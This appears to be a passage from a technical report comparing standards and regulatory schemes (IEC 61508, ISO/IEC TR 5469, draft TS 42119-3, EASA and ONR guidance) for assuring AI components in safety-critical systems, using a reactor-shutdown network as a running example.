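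Even a faithful explanation may do harm if it makes people less critical. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention people's natural tendency to trust automation too much. An operator who checks the AI's decisions acts as a monitor, so if convincing explanations raise the operator's miss rate from 10% to 30%, three times as many wrong decisions get through. Engineers can test for this by giving operators a mix of right and wrong decisions, with and without explanations, and counting how many wrong ones they accept.

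Accident investigators have more time and different questions. They may want to know whether the function would have shut the reactor down if the pressure sensor had worked. If the plant has stored the inputs and the exact version of the model, they can change that one reading and run the model again, which answers the question exactly for that case. As the experiments on rounding showed, they may also need the same hardware and software settings. Requiring plants to keep these records would probably help investigators more than requiring them to store a SHAP plot with every decision.

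Standards bodies have begun to cover explanations too. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification on explainability, covers explanations in numbers, pictures, text or examples, methods for evaluating them, and their role in verification and validation. Annex B of the ISO/IEC draft on verifying AI systems covers the "qualitative evaluation of explainability" of classification models. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second version of the draft for approval in February 2026.

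The first version lists SHAP, LIME and saliency maps under "evaluation", along with performance benchmarks and user tests. It lists formal methods separately, as ways to establish that a system has a given property. A developer who follows this classification can present a SHAP plot alongside test results, but not in place of a proof.

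## How standards and regulators guide the choice

A developer has to decide whether a component needs evaluation, such as a SHAP plot, or a formal method, such as a proof. Several published schemes help with this decision. IEC 61508 starts from the safety integrity level, while newer documents start from the kind of AI the component contains and what it does in the system. Some regulators leave the choice to developers and judge their arguments.

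### Techniques ranked by integrity level

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists techniques for each phase of development and rates them for each SIL. These are some of its ratings for checking software:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
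| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The ratings depend on the SIL but not on how the software works, so they show how much rigour a function needs but not which technique can provide it. A verifier can prove the shutdown rule for a network with two inputs in moments, so there is little reason to skip the proof even at SIL 1. For a pedestrian detector at SIL 4, formal proof is highly recommended, but nobody can write down the property to be proven. Probabilistic testing is most strongly recommended at SIL 4, where it is hardest to do, because a claim of SIL 4 needs at least a hundred times as many failure-free tests as the weakest claim of SIL 2.

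Another annex links techniques to properties, and IEC keeps it in the draft of the third edition. Most of these properties describe the development work, such as whether the verification was complete and correct. An engineer therefore can't use the annex to find a technique for proving a property such as monotonicity in temperature.

The names of the techniques also cause difficulty. *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* proposes adding a commentary to each one, from a paragraph for simple techniques to a short essay for "formal methods". It notes that users otherwise get their guidance from commercial training courses, which nobody controls. In a 2024 supplement on mathematical techniques, IEC describes the list as a mix of generic and specific entries and warns that software developed with the recommended methods may still fail while running.

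The supplement introduces the "assurance point", which consists of two items, such as a requirement and a program, and a property relating them that can be proven mathematically. For a hand-written shutdown program, engineers could prove that the source code meets the requirement and that the machine code behaves like the source code. Together, these proofs would show that the program running in the plant meets the requirement.

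Training breaks this chain because no theorem shows that a network's weights are the right ones for its training data. But the shutdown rule and the finished network also form an assurance point, so engineers can use a network verifier to prove directly that the network obeys the rule.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. The European standard for railway software has a broader entry for AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques. According to *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment would give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety and clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools.

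### Classes of AI and levels of use

ISO and IEC took a different approach in TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its example scheme uses the class of the AI technology and its usage level.

The class depends on whether suitable methods exist:

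- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is adequate.

One component can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III.

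The same AI method can fall into different classes. A simple model whose parameters engineers set by hand is usually in class I. A learned model can also be in class I if engineers analyse and verify its parameters after training, or if they extract knowledge from it, validate this knowledge and use it to build a new model. The learned decision tree with three boxes could therefore be in class I, but an ensemble of 100 trees probably could not.

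TR 5469 describes neural networks as often too complex to review like ordinary code, but this depends on their size. The three-neuron shutdown network is small enough that anyone can rewrite it as t − 0.5 and review that formula.

The usage level depends on what the AI does. The examples from the reactor are illustrations:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Network that triggers a shutdown |
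| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | Model that looks for signs of a faulty sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | Language model that writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | Language model that writes the sensor diagnostics |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Model whose choice of target temperature affects how often the reactor needs a shutdown |
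| D | Not part of the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | Model that schedules deliveries on an isolated computer |

The class and the level together determine what the developer should do:

| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Use existing standards | Use existing concepts and additional methods | No adequate methods known |
| D | Use existing standards | Use existing standards | Use existing standards |

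The scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation only at level D.

For a language model that chooses the target temperature, the boundary between levels C and D matters most. Nobody can verify how the model reads log entries, so it is probably in class III, and the scheme offers no route to approval for that class at level C. If engineers add the limiter and prove that no output of the model can bring the reactor near the shutdown threshold, they have a good argument for level D, where the model's class no longer matters. That proof covers only a few lines of ordinary code, but it helps approval more than any improvement to the model would. TR 5469 similarly favors an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI alone.

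### How a pedestrian detector gets into class II

One of TR 5469's two examples of AI at level A1 is a neural network that processes images from a car's camera. It belongs to class II because developers can find methods for each property they want, including robustness and "specifiability" (here, being able to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image).

The suggested methods for specifiability concern the data. Developers specify how many images they need, which kinds of road and weather the images should cover, and how people should label them. In one labelling policy, two people mark each image independently and a third marks a random 10% of the images. This makes the labels more reliable, but it doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian. The choice of class, which is the scheme's most important input, is therefore partly a matter of opinion. Another assessor could reasonably put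 the same network in class III, where the scheme offers no way to approve it.

The other example is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network turns camera images into a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software then checks for a safety violation and, if necessary, stops the motor.

Class II is much more convincing here, because testers can measure the true distance with another instrument. Developers can also use existing standards for safety sensors, which break the detection of a person down into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a given tolerance. A robot that stops for any object in its path doesn't need a definition of a person. Developers can therefore sometimes make a task verifiable by changing what the network outputs.

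### Conventional techniques applied to AI

An annex of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 and assesses each entry for AI. Most of them still apply, but some need changes:

| Technique | Assessment for AI |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | Possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI application |
| Static analysis | Suitable for software libraries, more difficult for the model |
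| Probabilistic testing | Suitable, with a target probability and a systematic specification of the test set |
| Running every statement and branch in tests | Possible for the code, but covering the input space may be difficult |
| Limits on the size of modules | Limit the number of neurons, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Diverse monitors | Suitable, but developers should also consider diversity in the training data |
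| Design without stored states | Not appropriate |

The stated reason for the first assessment is the size of the executable code. That reason is fair for a complete driving system, but developers rarely need to prove everything about a system. They need to prove the shutdown rule, and current verifiers can prove such rules for small networks. The last assessment seems wrong for many models, including the shutdown network, which has no memory.

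### The role of transparency

TR 5469 distinguishes transparency from explainability. A system is transparent if the people concerned can get appropriate information about its internal processes. It is explainable if it expresses the important factors behind a result in a way that people understand. Publishing every weight of a network would make it very transparent but hardly explainable. A system can often be explainable enough without being very transparent, and too much information may confuse people or reveal trade secrets.

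Both qualities can affect the class, though neither determines it directly. If engineers understood a learned model well enough, they could assure it much as they would conventional software, or write a conventional program that does the same thing. TR 5469 considers it impractical to demand this for every class II system. It also warns that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand, and mentions tools that produce simpler trees for experts to review.

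Partial explanations have a smaller role. Heat maps of a network's internal activity can help engineers find out why it does not behave as intended. They then check whether the explanation is consistent with the safety requirements. But understanding only the middle layers is not enough to justify a safety claim, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate the explanation.

TR 5469 recommends a documented evaluation of interpretability even where full explanations are not possible. Developers can use it to compare models before choosing one, and investigators can use it after an accident. The evaluation should cover whether the intended audience understands the information and whether the explanations are correct, complete and reproducible. The experiments with SHAP and LIME showed that correctness is the hardest of these to establish.

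### The successor to TR 5469

An assessor cannot enforce guidance alone. The successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440, a series of technical specifications with the same title. BSI, the British standards body, says a successor is needed because existing cross-industry standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI experts and functional safety experts is writing the series.

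The German standards institute DIN's project description, *Artificial intelligence*, covers Part 1, which sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, with several stages left before publication.

The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on the series. In the draft of Part 1, IEC applies the standard to class I software directly, but to class II software only with the additional requirements of TS 22440. IEC also allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs. A manufacturer could therefore run a class III model on a SIL 2 processor, but the processor's rating would not make the model's decisions more trustworthy.

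The draft of Part 3 still grades techniques by the required level of protection against systematic failures, according to IEC's description of the draft's scope. IEC registered this part for final approval on 1 June 2026. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II components to requirements they can't yet apply.

### Choosing among formal methods

A developer who has decided on a formal method still has to choose which one to use. The draft specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence*, which covers verifying AI systems, compares methods by soundness, completeness, the size of model they can handle and the effort they require. The final draft went to a vote in July 2025 and returned to the committee in October. A second version followed in February 2026, but the specification was still unpublished in April.

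The draft treats conventional testing as the baseline for effort and lists runtime monitoring, model checking and theorem proving as additions. More thorough methods generally require more expertise. This rule is useful for budgeting, but the methods also check different things. A monitor can detect a broken sensor that nobody accounted for in a proof. Model checking can be as conclusive as theorem proving for a program with a few modes.

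For neural networks, the draft describes a trade-off:

| Method | Soundness | Completeness | Size of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | Sound | May fail to prove a true property | Larger |
| Constraint solving | Potentially unsound in specific cases | Typically complete | Smaller |

This comparison favours a solver for the shutdown network, because the network is tiny and an exact answer matters more than speed, and abstract interpretation for a large image classifier. Since safety software needs soundness first, the engineer should also find out when the solver is unsound. Rounding is one possible cause, and it can affect both kinds of tool.

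The leading verifiers combine both approaches, which makes the trade-off less severe. A developer in 2026 would usually start with one of these tools instead of choosing a single approach.

The draft also defines soundness and completeness twice. The second set of definitions is the usual one, but the first, shorter set, read literally, swaps the two terms. In that set, soundness means correctly identifying all valid behaviours, and completeness means correctly identifying all invalid ones. But a verifier that identifies every invalid behaviour never approves a bad function, which is what soundness requires.

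Another passage recommends strengthening the conditions of a property when the solver can neither prove nor refute it. Suppose the solver gives no answer for t ≥ 0.8, so the engineer changes the condition to t ≥ 0.85 and the proof succeeds. The new proof does not cover temperatures between 0.80 and 0.85, where the reactor also needs a shutdown. Splitting the original region into smaller ones would preserve the requirement.

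With CAISAR, the platform by Alberti and colleagues, an engineer writes the property once, and the platform translates it and the model into a form that a suitable prover accepts. The engineer can then try several provers instead of predicting which one will work, though there is no guarantee of an answer. The engineer can also cross-check results, which is valuable because many verifiers in the 2026 competition gave wrong answers. If one prover reports that a property holds and another finds a valid counterexample, either the first prover has an error or the translation went wrong.

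In a June 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues compare profiles of autonomous systems with profiles of verification techniques, so that developers can look for techniques that suit their system. This comparison takes more into account than a SIL or a type of model. However, the ratings are subjective, and a specialist in theorem proving may rate it as less laborious than a newcomer would. Developers can use the profiles to make a shortlist, but a trial on a small part of the real system is better evidence that a technique will work.

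### Matching methods to objectives in aviation

Aviation regulators start with a list of objectives and ask developers how they will meet each one. In a joint study called ForMuLA (2023), EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined where formal methods could help. Their example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from recent sensor readings.

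One objective in EASA's guidance is that a trained model should be stable. Here, this means that small changes in the readings should cause only small changes in the estimated remaining life. Another property, monotonicity, comes from engineering knowledge: if an indicator of wear increases and all other readings stay the same, the estimated life must not increase.

A network verifier suits both properties because each has an exact definition and covers a continuous range of inputs. The second is also closely related to safety, since an estimate that is too long may leave a worn part in the aircraft, whereas one that is too short wastes a good part.

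Networks of this kind later became a benchmark in the neural network verification competition, where the best tools solved every problem in 2026. But the benchmark's stability and monotonicity problems are local, so solving them doesn't show that the network is monotonic everywhere. Showing that the network generalises to new parts is a different objective and needs statistical evidence, which the MLEAP project examined.

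This approach has an advantage over a table of techniques, because the developer has to explain what each piece of evidence is for. A proof of stability can't replace evidence that the training data represent the aircraft's real operating conditions.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not more advanced automation. It also separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for people who use the system in flight. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed rules.

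Industry is writing a matching standard for the development process, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft when Valot and colleagues worked with it in 2025.

### Nuclear regulators and the IET

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) generally sets goals and leaves the choice of methods to the operator. The operator presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe. In 2024, ONR and its counterparts in the United States and Canada published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. They recommend starting from existing engineering practice and considering how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

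An AI system's autonomy and the consequences of its errors do not always rise together. A network that shuts the reactor down by itself has full autonomy, and a missed shutdown could be disastrous. A language model that summarises plant data has little autonomy, but an operator who relies on a wrong summary may still make a serious mistake. Adelard's 2026 work for ONR adds a third factor, whether the rest of the system can tolerate any output of the AI.

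ONR has also used a regulatory sandbox, in which developers discuss proposed uses of AI with the regulator before they seek permission. The sandbox is particularly useful where no standard defines what evidence is sufficient, because developers can find out that an argument is too weak before they build the system.

The value of explainability in a safety case depends on the claim it supports. If the claim is that an operator will notice the AI's mistakes, the operator needs explanations, and tests should show that they help. An explanation of the model adds almost nothing when the claim is that a limiter makes every output harmless.

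IET recommends an order of preference:

1. Apply existing standards to the AI component.
2. If that is impossible, argue that other evidence provides equivalent assurance.
3. Otherwise, keep the AI away from safety.

The learned decision tree with three boxes could follow the first route, since engineers can review it like a written program. The shutdown network would need the second route, because nobody can trace its weights back to requirements. Its developers could offer a proof of the shutdown rule, tests on the target computer and a fixed runtime environment. The language model belongs on the third route, behind a limiter and an independent shutdown function.

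A developer who takes the second route and argues for equivalence has no number to match, because nobody measures the failure rate of conventional software. For the shutdown rule, a proof for every input is arguably stronger than the evidence for most conventional programs. For a camera, developers can offer a measured failure rate, but an assessor can't easily compare it with a code review and a list of completed development steps.

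### Where the schemes disagree

The differences become clearer when the schemes assess the same component, here the shutdown network at SIL 2:

| Scheme | Starting point | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | SIL | Formal proof recommended, static analysis and testing highly recommended |
| TR 5469 | Class and usage level | Class II at level A1: existing concepts and additional methods |
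| Draft TS 42119-3 | Soundness, completeness, scale and effort | A solver, because the network is small |
| IET | Whether existing standards fit | An argument for equivalence |

Most of these answers are compatible. A developer could use TR 5469 to find out that the network needs additional methods, use the draft TS 42119-3 to choose a solver, and then use the solver's result as part of an argument for equivalence. The SIL would determine how rigorous the rest of the work has to be.

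The schemes differ on how much formal proof can contribute. TR 5469 treats it as barely feasible for a complete AI application, while the draft TS 42119-3 makes it one of three main approaches, alongside simulation and evaluation. ForMuLA largely resolves this difference by focusing on single properties, because a proof can be valuable even if it covers only one requirement.

TR 5469 suggests that sufficiently explainable AI could one day qualify for conventional assurance, whereas the draft TS 42119-3 classifies explanation tools under evaluation. The draft's position fits current tools better. The prospect in TR 5469 is realistic mainly for models small enough for engineers to read or rewrite.

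The deepest disagreement is over whether to use AI in a safety function at all. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists one use of AI and discourages it at most safety integrity levels. The IET would exclude AI unless developers can justify using it. TR 5469 and the next edition of IEC 61508 accept class II AI technology under additional conditions.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who defended AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. One day, people might instead have to explain why they left out an AI system that would have prevented an accident. Some people think that day will never come, while others think it has already arrived for applications with few inputs.

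The reactor's operators could avoid much of this dispute by installing a conventional switch that shuts the reactor down whenever t is at least 0.8. The network would run alongside the switch and could trigger shutdowns below 0.8, but could never block the switch. If the plant is acceptably safe with the switch alone, the network fits level C of TR 5469, which covers AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. Engineers would still have to show that the network cannot interfere with the switch and does not cause so many false alarms that operators disconnect it.
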